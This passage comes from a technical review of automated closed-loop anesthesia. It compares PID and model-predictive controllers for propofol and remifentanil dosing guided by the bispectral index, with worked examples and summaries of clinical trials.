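In 1999 Kenny and Mantzaridis published results from 100 surgical patients treated with their proportional-integral cascade. It controlled the auditory evoked potential index, a score computed from the brain's electrical response to sounds. The patients breathed for themselves, so an overdose could show in their breathing. The index averaged 73.5 before induction, 37.8 during surgery and 89.7 when consciousness returned. Twenty-two patients needed help with breathing before the incision, and four of them needed it for more than five minutes afterwards. Nobody was aware during surgery, and all said they would accept the same anesthetic again. However, the conditions were favorable, because the operations were on the body surface and the patients also received the opioid alfentanil and nitrous oxide.

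In *Closed-loop Control of Anesthesia Using Bispectral Index*, Absalom and colleagues (2002) connected the same algorithm to a BIS monitor and studied ten patients having a hip or knee replaced, with an epidural to numb the lower body and no muscle relaxant. An anesthetist induced anesthesia manually, judged when it was adequate and used the BIS reading then as the target BIS (median 48). The computer then read BIS every 5 seconds and changed the target propofol concentration every 30 seconds, within fixed limits. The paper calls the algorithm PID, but Absalom and Kenny's conference poster, *Closed-loop control of anaesthesia using the Bispectral Index*, calls it proportional-integral.

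Automatic control lasted a median of 72 minutes. MDPE was 2.2 percent, MDAPE 8.0 percent and wobble 7.3 percent. These scores are respectable, but BIS oscillated around the target in three of the ten patients. In a fourth, the surgeon's work on the hip pulled on the airway device. Within 90 seconds, BIS rose from 50 to 84 and the patient began to grunt and move. The controller raised the propofol concentration from 2.2 to 5 µg/mL. The patient stopped moving, and BIS fell sharply to 34.

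Absalom and colleagues offered several explanations for the oscillation. The controller's gains, which the software did not let anyone change, may not have suited those patients. The TCI pump also targeted a blood concentration without accounting for propofol's delay in reaching the brain, so BIS could keep falling after the controller had begun to lower the propofol target. The worst oscillation was in a patient with a BIS target of 57, and it lessened markedly when the anesthetist lowered the target to 45. This patient may have been so close to waking that small stimuli caused large jumps in BIS.

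In 2002, Leslie and colleagues used PID control to sedate 16 colonoscopy patients, aiming to keep them drowsy but rousable at a median BIS target of 80. MDAPE was 7 percent, or about 5.6 BIS points. The orthopedic patients had a higher MDAPE, 8 percent, but a smaller error in BIS points, about 3.8, because their target was much lower. No patient stopped breathing or needed airway support. Eight moaned or moved and four remembered part of the procedure, which is less concerning under sedation than under general anesthesia. Moore and colleagues note that BIS oscillated in this study too.

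Two other PID systems date from 2000, one by Sakai and co-workers and one by Morley and co-workers. The review chapter *Closed Loop Control of Anaesthetic Effect* reports stable circulation during surgery and quick recovery with both systems.

### Feedback that sets the target of a TCI pump

A group led by Ngai Liu at the Hôpital Foch, near Paris, developed the two-level arrangement further. *Titration of propofol for anesthetic induction and maintenance* (Liu, Chazot and colleagues, 2006) describes a system in which a proportional-differential algorithm compares BIS with its target and sets the propofol concentration that a TCI pump should reach. The system controls both induction and maintenance, and the group tested it against manual control in a randomized trial.

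Suppose, using invented gains, that the requested concentration is 3.0 µg/mL and BIS has risen from 54 to 60 since the last update, against a target of 50. The outer level adds 0.02 µg/mL for each point of error and 0.03 µg/mL for each point of rise, for a total of 0.38 µg/mL. The inner level then calculates the dosing needed to raise the blood concentration to 3.38 µg/mL. With a central volume of 16 liters, it gives about 6 mg at once and then a slightly faster infusion.

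This example has no integral term and needs none, because each update changes the existing target, making the target a running total of past corrections. The 0.02 per point of error accumulates exactly as an integral term would, and the 0.03 per point of rise adds up to a proportional term. A proportional-differential rule for *changes* in the target is thus a proportional-integral rule for the target, so it is hard to interpret an algorithm's name without knowing what the algorithm adjusts.

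### One set of gains for a whole family of patients

Early designers tuned their gains largely by trial and error. A group at the University of British Columbia used robust control, a more systematic method that accepts a set of gains only if the loop is stable by a margin for every one of many patient models.

Engineers express that room as margins. The gain margin is the factor by which a patient's sensitivity could rise before the loop began to oscillate indefinitely. In the delay example above, the low gain of 0.05 has a gain margin of 4, because a patient in whom 1 mg/min moved BIS by 20 points instead of 5 would swing as the high-gain patient did. The delay margin is the extra delay the loop could tolerate. The low-gain loop would still settle if the delay grew from two minutes to six, but not to seven. The phase margin is the lag the loop could tolerate, expressed as an angle, with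 360 degrees for one full swing.

Van Heusden, Dumont and colleagues (2014), in *Design and clinical evaluation of robust PID control of propofol anesthesia*, started with recordings from 30 children under manually controlled anesthesia, 14 of which were good enough to yield a model. The proportional term of their chosen controller gave 9 µg/kg/min of propofol for each point of error on the NeuroSense index, which has a scale similar to that of BIS. The integral term took 225 seconds of constant error to match the proportional term. Across the 14 models, the median gain margin was 8.3 and the smallest was 4.0. The smallest delay margin was 209 seconds.

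The first 23 children treated with this controller stayed stable, but the depth index overshot by 10 points on average after induction, more than the simulations had predicted. Induction was also slower than the anesthesiologists wanted. The group derived 14 more models from the new recordings and retuned the controller on all 28 models. Retuning raised the proportional gain to 11 µg/kg/min per point and lowered the smallest gain margin to 1.9.

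Most of that fall came from adding 14 children to the model set rather than from the new gains, since a margin holds only for the patients in the set. When van Heusden and colleagues checked the original controller against the 28 models, its smallest gain margin was 2.1 instead of 4.0, and its smallest delay margin was 113 seconds instead of 209.

Van Heusden and colleagues tested the controller in 102 children aged 6 to 17 having gut endoscopies, 71 of them with the final design. In those 71, the index was within 10 points of the target for a median of 89 percent of the time, with a median MDAPE of 8.4 percent. The researchers saw no oscillation in any child. Induction took a median of 3.6 minutes but ranged from 1.3 to 6.1, because gains low enough to be safe for the most sensitive child are slow for the least sensitive. One child's index did not change for two and a half minutes, then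 dropped abruptly past the target. Eleven of the 102 children needed help with a blocked airway or paused breathing. This happened in 10 of the 71 with the faster final design and 1 of the 31 before it, a difference that chance could explain.

The anesthesiologists could give extra propofol by hand, and did so during maintenance in 10 of the 71. In the worst cases, stimulation raised the index sharply and the child moved. Endoscopy is less stimulating than surgery, and van Heusden and colleagues concluded that more stimulating procedures would require controlling remifentanil as well.

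### Controlling two drugs from one number

A controller that doses both propofol and remifentanil from an EEG index has to set two doses from one measurement. Under the interaction formula from the first section, with α set at 2 for illustration and a propofol C50 of 2.65 µg/mL, a BIS of 50 can come from 2.3 µg/mL of propofol with remifentanil at 5 percent of its own C50, or from 1.5 µg/mL with remifentanil at 20 percent. The patient with more remifentanil is better protected against the next incision. A PID equation does not determine which combination to use, so the designer has to add a rule, such as the French rule described earlier, which adjusts remifentanil alone for small errors and both drugs for larger ones.

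Liu's group built PID controllers that gave both propofol and remifentanil. HealthDay's *Automated Propofol and Remifentanil Delivery Effective* describes one guided by BIS. *Feasibility of closed-loop titration of propofol and remifentanil* (Liu, Le Guen and colleagues, 2012) describes a dual-loop controller that used a different EEG monitor, M-Entropy. The group tested both against manual dosing in surgical patients. Better EEG control would not show that the opioid dose was right, because an EEG index measures pain relief only indirectly.

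### Can fixed gains suit every patient?

Moore and colleagues, arguing for reinforcement learning, said that PID control with constant gains is unsuitable for anesthesia because the delay varies, patients differ, the dose-effect curve is nonlinear and the signal is noisy. They argued that a controller tuned for one patient at one depth would do badly when either changed. As evidence, they cited their own simulations and the oscillations that Absalom and Leslie had reported.

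The clinical part of that evidence is weaker than it looks, because the gains used in Absalom's patients came from simulations and trials with the auditory index, a different sensor with a different response. Oscillation in three of ten patients under an untuned controller shows that tuning matters, but not that every set of fixed gains would have failed. The British Columbia series used gains chosen for a whole range of patients and had no oscillation in 102 children.

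The curvature of the dose-effect curve also need not make the controller unstable. With the constants used earlier, an extra 0.5 µg/mL at the effect site lowers BIS by 14 points where the curve is steepest, from 76 to 62, and by less everywhere else. If a controller is stable on the steepest stretch, its corrections are weaker and slower on the flatter parts, but it remains stable.

Differences between patients are harder to dismiss. In *Robust PID control of propofol anaesthesia*, Gonzalez-Cava, Bagge Carlson and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the harm caused by these differences from any harm caused by the simplicity of PID. The team, which included three of the British Columbia designers, used models of 47 children. For each child, they computed the best possible PID controller and, as a benchmark, a linear controller with 400 adjustable parameters, enough to approximate the best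 possible linear controller. They held both to the same limits on noise and overshoot and scored them on how well they suppressed a sudden rise in the depth index.

The 400-parameter controller performed only slightly better than the PID controller tuned for the same child. A single PID controller for all 47 children performed clearly worse than the individually tuned ones, but it still kept every simulated child between 40 and 60 after a disturbance of 10 points. Gonzalez-Cava and colleagues concluded that a more complex controller helps little unless uncertainty about the patient is also reduced.

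Fixed gains can be safe across many patients, which answers half of Moore's objection, but they give up performance that a controller matched to the individual could recover, which supports the other half. In the clinical series, age and weight explained little of the variation between children, so such a controller would have to learn each patient's response during the operation. Van Heusden and colleagues expected this to be technically hard to do robustly, and they considered their own results inconclusive on whether it was necessary. The comparison by Gonzalez-Cava and colleagues covers only linear controllers with fixed settings, and a controller that changes its own gains might do better.

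*Advanced DOA Regulation with a Whale-Optimized Fractional Order Fuzzy PID Framework* (Shahbandari and Mohseni, 2025) simulates a PID controller in which fuzzy rules adjust the three gains according to the error and its trend. The controller is also fractional-order, meaning that its integral and derivative need not have whole-number orders. An integral of order 0.5, for example, gives old errors less weight than recent ones. A search algorithm loosely modeled on how whales hunt chose the settings. On eight patient models, BIS settled in 2.5 minutes on average, compared with 3.2 for a fractional PID controller without the fuzzy rules, and the remaining error was 0.5 points instead of 1.2.

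Such a test can show little more than that the equations work on a computer. The eight patients differ in age, weight, height and sex, the traits that explained so little in real children, and the paper lists no differences in how sensitive their brains are to propofol. The results include no surgical stimulus or monitor noise, although the paper criticizes earlier studies for leaving these out. With noise of 3 BIS points, a 0.7-point improvement in steady-state error would be hard to notice in an operating room. The comparison includes no ordinary, well-tuned PID controller, so the study cannot show whether the added complexity is worthwhile. The citations are also careless, as several of those on depth of anesthesia (DOA) are to papers about antennas and the direction of arrival of radio signals, which has the same abbreviation.

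## Model-predictive control

During an operation, a PID controller works only from the error, without a model of the patient, although its designer may have used models to choose the gains. Model-based controllers use pharmacological equations throughout the operation, and some correct those equations as readings arrive. Schwilden's group did this in volunteers in 1987 by adjusting the pharmacokinetic half of the model. In 2001 Michel Struys, an anesthesiologist at Ghent University in Belgium, and his group reported a propofol controller that adjusted the other half, the S-shaped curve linking effect-site concentration to BIS.

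### Re-estimating the curve during surgery

The Ghent controller shifts the curve along the concentration axis. If BIS is higher than the curve predicts, the patient needs more drug than average, so the controller moves the curve toward higher concentrations. It then finds the concentration that should now produce the target BIS and sends it to a TCI system. However, one noisy reading can move the curve as far as a real difference in sensitivity would.

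De Smet, Struys and colleagues (2008), in *The accuracy and clinical feasibility of a new Bayesian-based closed-loop control system*, introduced a version that weighs each patient's readings against population averages. Neckebroek, Ionescu and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation*, give the quantity it minimizes. In simplified notation:

J = Σ w·(measured BIS − predicted BIS)²/σB² + (C50 − population C50)²/σC² + similar terms for the steepness h and the delay

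The first term penalizes differences between the curve and the readings, and the others penalize differences between the curve and the average patient's. The constants σB and σC set the typical size of these two kinds of difference. The weight w is 1 for the newest reading and falls to 0 at a set age, so readings older than that have no effect.

For example, take a population C50 of 2.5 µg/mL, a steepness of 3 and a calculated effect-site concentration of 2.5 µg/mL. The model predicts a BIS of 50, but the monitor shows 62. Let σB be 10 BIS points and σC be 0.5 µg/mL, and adjust only C50:

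| Trial C50 (µg/mL) | Predicted BIS | Penalty for missing the reading | Penalty for leaving the average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 50 | 1.44 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 2.65 | 54 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 2.78 | 58 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 2.94 | 62 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The total is lowest at 2.78, so the controller requests 2.78 µg/mL to reach a BIS of 50. If it had shifted the curve to fit the single reading exactly, it would have requested 2.94. After ten readings of 62 at the same concentration, all with full weight, the estimate would rise to about 2.9, because this patient's readings would then outweigh the average.

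The 2.5 µg/mL is calculated rather than measured, so this update, like Schwilden's, cannot distinguish an insensitive brain from unusually fast drug clearance.

### Planning several minutes ahead

Model-predictive control (MPC) also uses the model to predict how the patient would respond to many dosing plans. At each step, the controller finds the best plan within the dose limits, gives only its first dose, then recalculates with the next reading.

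To simulate the patient, the controller needs the compartment equations in steps. For the adult in the first section's single-dose example, with one-minute steps and u in mg/min, they become

C1(next) = 0.763·C1 + 0.055·u

Ce(next) = 0.256·C1 + 0.705·Ce + 0.009·u

Engineers write such a set compactly as a state equation, x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k). The state x lists the concentrations, and the matrices A and B hold the numbers above.

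To rank the plans, the controller needs a cost. A common form, which Pawłowski, Schiavo and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Control Using MISO Approach for Drug Co-administration in Anesthesia*, use for the propofol concentration rather than BIS directly, is

J = Σ (predicted value − target)² + λ·Σ (change in infusion rate)²

The first sum runs over the prediction horizon, the future period that the controller simulates. The constant λ sets how strongly the controller avoids abrupt dose changes. The limits, such as 0 ≤ u ≤ 30 mg/min, are separate conditions, and the controller rejects any plan that breaks them.

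Suppose this adult has received 30 mg/min for three minutes. BIS is 78 and the target is 50. The controller looks four minutes ahead, with λ at 0.1, and to keep the example short it compares only four rates, each held constant:

| Rate (mg/min) | BIS after 1 min | 2 min | 3 min | 4 min | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 56 | 39 | 28 | 22 | 1,420 |
| 20 | 59 | 45 | 37 | 32 | 600 |
| 10 | 61 | 52 | 49 | 47 | 180 |
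| 0 | 63 | 60 | 63 | 68 | 860 |

The controller cuts the infusion to 10 mg/min although BIS is still 28 points above the target, because its model accounts for the propofol already in the blood, which is enough to bring BIS down to 60 without more drug. A proportional controller would still be giving a high dose at that point. The model-predictive controller plans again a minute later. If BIS is then 66 instead of the predicted 61, the new plan uses the measured value.

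The table also shows why the horizon matters. If the controller predicted only one minute ahead, it would choose 30 mg/min, because that rate brings BIS closest to 50 after a minute. The overdose appears only in the later columns. A longer horizon avoids this error but relies more on the model.

The S-shaped curve makes the best plan harder to find, because equal changes in concentration do not produce equal changes in BIS. Many designs avoid this problem by using the inverse of the curve to convert the measured and target BIS into concentrations. They plan with those concentrations, because the equations are then linear and a computer can find the best plan quickly and reliably.

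### Estimating the concentrations

The example assumed that the controller had both concentrations. In practice it has only the exact record of past doses and a noisy BIS reading, and state estimation combines these to infer the concentrations.

The most common method, the Kalman filter, alternates between two steps. It first runs the state equation forward to get a prediction, then corrects the prediction:

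new estimate = prediction + K·(measurement − prediction)

For a single quantity, the Kalman gain is K = P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction error and R is the variance of the measurement error. A noisy monitor makes K small, so each reading moves the estimate only a little. In the example, the model predicts an effect-site concentration of 2.22 µg/mL a minute later, but a BIS reading of 66 corresponds to 2.05 µg/mL on the curve. With K at 0.3, the estimate becomes 2.17 µg/mL. The full filter also corrects the blood concentration, which affects BIS only later. An extended Kalman filter approximates the S-curve by its tangent at the current estimate.

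A moving-horizon estimator instead refits the last few minutes of data at every step, finding the concentrations, and optionally the patient's C50 and steepness, that best reproduce those readings. It can use the exact curve and exclude impossible answers such as a negative concentration, but it needs more computation. The Ghent group's Bayesian update is closely related, since it also fits a window of recent readings and penalizes departures from prior values.

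A controller can also keep several patient models and plan with the one that best matches the data. *Automated Multi-Drugs Administration During Total Intravenous Anesthesia Using Multi-Model Predictive Control* (2023) presents such a controller for dosing both propofol and remifentanil. The paper compares it with ordinary nonlinear MPC and a PID controller on a simulated population, and describes the results as preliminary.

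### When the model is wrong

Suppose the adult in the example has a C50 of 2.0 µg/mL instead of the model's 2.65, and so is more sensitive to the drug. After three minutes at 30 mg/min, BIS would be 63 instead of the predicted 78. A controller that ignored the discrepancy would aim for 2.65 µg/mL and lower this patient's BIS to 33.

Many MPC designs treat the discrepancy as a constant disturbance and add it to every prediction. Here the controller would treat the reading of 63 as a concentration 0.53 µg/mL higher than the model's, and so aim for 2.12 µg/mL. That corresponds to a BIS of 46 in this patient, and later readings would remove most of the remaining error. But the pump has already delivered 90 mg of propofol before the correction, so BIS would fall to about 42 even if the pump stopped at the third minute.

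The controller can therefore eventually reach the target even if the curve is wrong. As Sawaguchi, Furutani and colleagues (2008) explain in *A Model-Predictive Hypnosis Control System Under Total Intravenous Anesthesia*, the controller converts the reading and the target with the same curve, so the two converted values can match only when BIS is on target. Errors in timing are more dangerous, because if the drug acts later than the model predicts, the controller may respond to an error that an earlier dose is about to correct, as the high-gain integral controller did in the previous section.

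Sawaguchi's group at Kyoto University reduced both kinds of error by fitting the model to each patient during induction. In preliminary recordings from 47 patients, the delay averaged 68 seconds with a standard deviation of 34, so one fixed value would have suited few of them. Before automatic control began, the system gave every patient the same opening dose, 2 mg/kg over one minute followed by a slow infusion, and estimated the delay, C50 and steepness from the fall in BIS. It moved any estimate outside a permitted range to the nearest limit, and used default values if the signal was poor.

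### Predictive control in patients

The Kyoto group randomly assigned 160 patients having day surgery to this system or to manual control. In the 79 patients analyzed under automatic control, BIS stayed between 40 and 60 for more of the time and the average propofol infusion rate was lower, but the patients did not wake sooner. Sawaguchi and colleagues suggest that an anesthesiologist would not raise the dose for a jump in BIS while the surgeon was closing the skin, whereas their controller did not take the stage of the operation into account. One author gave all the manual anesthetics, so the trial compared the system with only one person's practice.

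The system's MDPE and MDAPE were worse than those in several earlier closed-loop studies. Sawaguchi and colleagues partly blamed the weaker pain relief they had chosen so that patients could go home sooner. They also blamed a safety rule they had added to the controller, which gave a rapid extra dose when BIS rose more than 15 points above the target and stopped it when BIS had fallen to within 10 points of the target or the dose had reached a set limit. Unlike the predictive part of the controller, this rule ignored the delay, so BIS sometimes went on to undershoot the target.

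In *Robust Predictive Control Strategy Applied for Propofol Dosing Using BIS* (2008), Ionescu, De Keyser and colleagues in Ghent tested EPSAC, a general-purpose industrial form of MPC, entirely in simulation. They used 12 patient models and compared EPSAC with an algorithm designed specifically for anesthesia. The same group then took the method to intensive care.

That study, the pilot by Neckebroek and colleagues, compared EPSAC with the Bayesian controller and with a TCI pump adjusted by clinicians, all in patients sedated after heart bypass surgery. EPSAC used the average dose-effect curve for every patient, predicted ten samples ahead, planned a single infusion rate for that whole period and put no penalty on the dose. The table gives medians.

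| | EPSAC | Bayesian | Clinicians with TCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| BIS | 42 | 43 | 43 |
| MDPE (%) | −4.2 | −6.7 | −14 |
| MDAPE (%) | 8.4 | 9.4 | 16 |
| Wobble (%) | 7.3 | 6.2 | 9 |
| Time with BIS 40 to 60 (%) | 68 | 75 | 68 |
| Propofol at effect site (µg/mL) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Much of both computers' apparent advantage in accuracy over the clinicians comes from the scoring. The clinicians had instructions to keep BIS anywhere between 40 and 60, but the researchers scored them against 50. The computers' median targets were 44 and 45. The same BIS of 43 is 14 percent below 50 but only about 4 percent below 45. The spread between patients is better evidence for automation. Individual patients' median BIS ranged from 30 to 54 under the clinicians, 39 to 49 under EPSAC, and 41 to 46 under the Bayesian controller.

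The pilot study does not show which of the two computers is better, because the groups were small and the researchers did not randomize patients. Patients under EPSAC also received more remifentanil in the later hours, which makes BIS easier to hold steady.

A third team, at the University of Brescia in Italy, tried MPC in four people having plastic surgery. Pawlowski, Schiavo and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Results of an MPC Strategy for Total Intravenous Anesthesia*, report that induction took less than two minutes in each patient. During maintenance, BIS was between 40 and 60 for 58 to 75 percent of the time, and most of the rest was below 40. BIS oscillated in one patient. The anesthesiologist controlled the opioid by hand, and the controller had no information about it, which may explain some of the swings. The trial showed that MPC can run a real anesthetic, but it was not meant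 to show that MPC outperforms an anesthesiologist.

### Fewer changes of dose

An MPC controller may recalculate the infusion rate every few seconds, far more often than anesthesiologists adjust it, so noise in BIS makes the rate fluctuate. These fluctuations do little harm when the patient's body smooths them out, but Gonzalez-Cava and colleagues point out that a supervising anesthesiologist may switch the controller to manual if its output varies violently.

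Several designs therefore imitate human practice. One replaces the target with a range, so readings inside it incur no penalty and do not prompt a dose change. Another combines MPC with a PID controller that acts only when a set event occurs. The Brescia group built an event-based MPC with a dead band, so small changes in the signal do not trigger a new calculation. In *Event-based MPC for propofol administration in anesthesia*, Pawlowski, Schiavo and colleagues (2023) found in simulation that it used about 2 percent less drug than the conventional version, but the accumulated error in BIS was about 11 percent larger. A 2 percent saving in propofol is unlikely to matter to a patient, so the argument for this controller is that it is easier to supervise.

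### Two recent designs and their guarantees

The latest work tries to prove in advance that an MPC controller will have two properties engineers usually want, recursive feasibility and asymptotic stability. Recursive feasibility means that if a plan within the limits exists now, one will exist at every later step. Asymptotic stability means that the patient's state settles at the target and, if it starts nearby, stays nearby.

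Raymond, Moussa and colleagues (2025), in *MPC for tracking for anesthesia dynamics*, proved both for a controller of propofol and remifentanil. Many combinations of the two drugs give a BIS of 50, and designers usually choose one by fixing the ratio. This controller instead chooses the final combination as it plans. It may settle on any pair of steady infusions that gives a BIS of 50 within the pump limits, and a separate cost function expresses the clinician's preference among them. An anesthesiologist could lower the remifentanil limit for a frail patient, and the controller would find another combination if one existed.

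The model uses the drug concentrations in the blood and at the effect site as its state and treats drug returning from muscle and fat as a slow disturbance, which the controller cancels by reducing the infusion. The proof assumes that the model is correct and that the controller receives noise-free values for every concentration, including those in muscle and fat. No monitor can supply these values. In a ten-minute simulation of one patient, a 56-year-old woman, the controller planned two minutes ahead in 5-second steps and brought BIS to 50. Because the simulation used only one patient and made the same assumptions as the proof, it illustrates the theorem but is not an adequate test of the controller.

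A later design by the same group is closer to practice. To address a weakness of conventional MPC, Raymond, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Model Predictive Control for Reference Tracking of Nonlinear Anesthesia Dynamics*, wrote the model in terms of changes in concentration and infusion rate instead of their absolute values. The conventional controller they used for comparison calculates from the model the steady infusion rate the patient should need and penalizes departures from it. If the calculated rate is 10 mg/min and the patient needs 13, the penalty holds the dose too low and BIS stays above the target. The incremental controller penalizes only changes, so it can settle at 13 without calculating the right rate. This gives it the benefit of a PID controller's integral term, and it still plans ahead.

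Both controllers were tested on 1,000 virtual patients aged 18 to 70, whose true parameters differed from those in the controller's model. The simulation included noise and a 10-point surgical disturbance lasting five minutes. A Kalman filter estimated the state every second, and the controllers planned five minutes ahead. The third version in the table approaches the target gradually instead of aiming straight for it.

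| Controller | Accumulated BIS error | Lowest BIS | Settling time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional MPC | 11,809 | 37.3 | 3.0 |
| Incremental MPC | 9,258 | 36.9 | 3.1 |
| Incremental MPC, gradual target | 10,233 | 37.1 | 4.1 |

On average, the incremental controller reduced the accumulated error by 22 percent, mainly by removing the steady offset. It did not make induction safer, because the average patient's BIS still fell to about 37, below the surgical range. The gradual target raised that figure by only 0.2 points and added a minute to the settling time. The infusion rates also varied more than Raymond and colleagues consider consistent with clinical practice.

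The accompanying theorem guarantees recursive feasibility, stability and convergence of BIS to its target if the patient matches the model, the target is constant and the state is known exactly. Convergence also requires the estimator's output to agree eventually with the converted BIS reading. The proof allows for errors in the S-curve's steepness and starting value, for the reason Sawaguchi's group gave in 2008. It does not cover other model errors, noise or changing disturbances. The 1,000 simulations are the only evidence on these, and they cannot rule out failure in a patient unlike those simulated.

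### What dose limits secure

A PID controller can also clip its output at a maximum, but MPC accounts for the limits when it plans doses. If the pump will reach its maximum in the next minute, the plan already allows for that, so the windup described in the previous section need not occur. As long as the software and pump work correctly, the commanded dose will stay within the limits however the patient responds.

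Limits on the infusion do not directly limit the drugs' effect on the patient. Pawłowski and colleagues tested their two-drug controller on 500 random virtual patients during induction, limiting both the infusion rate and how fast it could change. The controller had each patient's correct pharmacokinetics but only an average dose-effect curve. The lowest BIS averaged 44 but reached 31.5 in the worst case, even though every dose was within the limits. The researchers considered this acceptable because BIS stayed above 30, the threshold they used to avoid burst suppression.

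Many limits are also too loose to protect an individual patient. The propofol limit in that study, 6.67 mg per second, is the pump's maximum rate and would deliver 100 mg in 15 seconds. In the intensive care pilot, the highest permitted effect-site concentration was 15 µg/mL, at which the study's average curve gives a BIS below 1. Limits this loose guard against gross software faults. The Kyoto system's ceiling of 20 mg/kg per hour, twice the manufacturer's recommended maximum, was closer to a clinical limit.

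A designer can add a limit on BIS itself, for example by rejecting any plan that takes it below 40. But the controller can apply this limit only to predicted BIS, so actual BIS may still fall below 40 in a patient who is more sensitive to the drug than the model predicts. A tighter limit on dose reduces this risk but leaves less drug available for a resistant patient who is waking up.

### Does MPC outperform PID?

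In theory, MPC should have only a small advantage over PID for much of an operation. When no limit is active, MPC with a linear model, a squared-error objective and a fixed estimator reduces to a linear controller with fixed settings. The comparison by Gonzalez-Cava's team in the previous section covered all such controllers and found little gain over an individually tuned PID controller. On that evidence, replacing PID with fixed-model MPC would do little to improve the response to an incision.

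MPC has more to offer than PID control when it can plan ahead. During induction, the pump may reach its limits, and planning can prevent an overshoot. MPC can also plan for a change of target, because the change is known in advance. In *Adjusting aggressiveness of Depth-of-Hypnosis PID control by MPC-based feedforward*, Paolino, Norlund and colleagues therefore use a PID controller for surgical disturbances and MPC for changes of target. MPC has another advantage when two drugs are given, because a cost function can be used to select between combinations that a PID equation leaves undetermined.

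PID controllers can also adapt to the patient. In *Individualized PID Control of Depth of Anesthesia Based on Patient Model Identification*, Soltesz, Hahn and colleagues started with a PID controller tuned for the whole population, fitted a model to each patient's induction data and then retuned the gains. This improved performance by 20 to 30 percent in simulations of 44 patients. When a study compares adaptive MPC with fixed PID, any advantage for MPC may therefore come from adaptation rather than prediction.

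Simulations can also favor a new controller because its designers tuned it more carefully than its rival. In 2021 Gonzalez-Cava and colleagues noted the lack of objective comparisons between types of controller, and the clinical results do not provide them. The children under PID control in British Columbia spent more of the time near the target than the four adults under MPC in Brescia. But the children were having endoscopies and the adults surgery, with different monitors and painkillers, so the difference is weak evidence of which algorithm is better.

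## Clinical trials and commercial products

Most trials compare a closed-loop system with an anesthesiologist who has the same monitor and target, and few compare one type of controller with another. The comparisons with anesthesiologists assign patients at random, so they are stronger evidence than the uneven clinical comparisons between PID and MPC.

### Propofol control in three multicenter trials

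*A Multicenter Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Anesthesia Delivery System* (2016) reports a trial of CLADS, the rule-like system mentioned earlier, in 242 adults having major surgery at six sites in India. CLADS controlled propofol from induction onward in one group, while in the other, anesthesiologists adjusted the infusion by hand, aiming for a BIS of 50. Both groups also received nitrous oxide and the opioid fentanyl. BIS stayed within 10 points of the target 81.4 percent of the time under CLADS and 55.3 percent under manual control.

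Median absolute performance error (MDAPE) was 10 percent with the closed-loop anesthesia delivery system (CLADS) and 18 percent with manual control, but wobble, which measures how much the error varies within a patient, was nearly equal, at 9 and 10 percent. A typical patient under manual control was therefore almost as steady as one under CLADS, but further from the target. The scores differed significantly between sites only under manual control.

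Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, tested CONCERT-CL, a system made by the Chinese company Veryark, in 180 adults at three hospitals. The system averages BIS over three minutes and looks up the TCI concentration assigned to that average. If BIS does not settle between 45 and 55, the system revises the assigned concentrations. In the comparison group, anesthesiologists used the same TCI pump and adjusted its target themselves.

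BIS was between 40 and 60 for 84.1 percent of maintenance under automatic control and 79.9 percent under manual control, a difference of about eight minutes in an operation of average length for the trial. The paper's text also claims less over-anesthesia with CONCERT-CL, but in its table BIS was below 40 for 11.7 percent of the time, against 14.5 percent under manual control, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers registered the trial only after enrolling the patients, so the registration cannot show that they chose their main outcome in advance.

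In *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, Hua, Du and colleagues (2024) tested the same machine in a randomized trial of 120 children aged 1 to 6 at three Chinese hospitals. Automatic control reduced the median share of time with BIS above 60 from 10.1 to 5.3 percent and left the time below 40 unchanged. Hua and colleagues suggest that it may therefore help prevent awareness, but they did not measure awareness.

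| Trial | Patients | BIS 40 to 60, automatic (% of time) | BIS 40 to 60, manual (% of time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLADS, adults | 242 | 81.4 | 55.3 |
| CONCERT-CL, adults | 180 | 84.1 | 79.9 |
| CONCERT-CL, preschool children | 120 | 79.9 | 73.6 |

The automatic groups' results differ by at most about 4 percentage points, while the manual groups' results differ by as much as 25. The improvement from closed-loop control therefore depended mostly on how good the manual control was. The adult CONCERT-CL trial admitted only experienced anesthesiologists and gave them TCI pumps, which may explain why their results were so close to the computer's. The CLADS figures also cover the whole anesthetic, including induction, when BIS starts near 100, above the target range.

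### Trials with two or three drugs

The main test of the French dual-loop controller, which doses propofol and remifentanil from BIS, was a trial that randomized 196 surgical patients. Becker's ASC's *Closed Loop System Improves Adjustment of Anesthesia Levels* reports a better global score than with manual dosing, and fewer episodes of anesthesia that was too deep or too light. The global score adds MDAPE to wobble and divides the sum by the fraction of time in range, so lower is better. In the CLADS trial, the score was 24 for the computer and 51 for the anesthesiologists.

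Hemmerling and colleagues describe results from the same French group in 160 patients. Those under automatic control woke about a minute sooner, a difference Hemmerling and colleagues consider clinically insignificant. Blood pressure, heart rate and the use of ephedrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, were the same in both groups. These measures are a better check on the opioid dose than BIS, which indicates little about pain relief, and they show neither benefit nor harm from automatic control. The group's leader reported in a personal communication that by 2011 the group had used the system in more than 1,600 patients without adverse events, but there was no comparison group.

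Hemmerling's team at McGill University in Montreal built McSleepy, which also controls the muscle relaxant. It adjusts the opioid according to a score from −9 to 9, calculated from heart rate and blood pressure. The anesthesiologist presses buttons to mark the stages of the operation. After the "20 minutes to the end" button is pressed, for example, McSleepy gives no more muscle relaxant. The anesthesiologist can also press a button to report that the patient is hard to ventilate by mask. McSleepy then withholds the relaxant, because a paralyzed patient who can't be ventilated may die. In preliminary results, McSleepy controlled hypnosis and pain relief better in 30 patients than anesthesiologists did in another 30. Pain relief was measured by the same score that McSleepy used to adjust the opioid, with values closer to zero counted as better.

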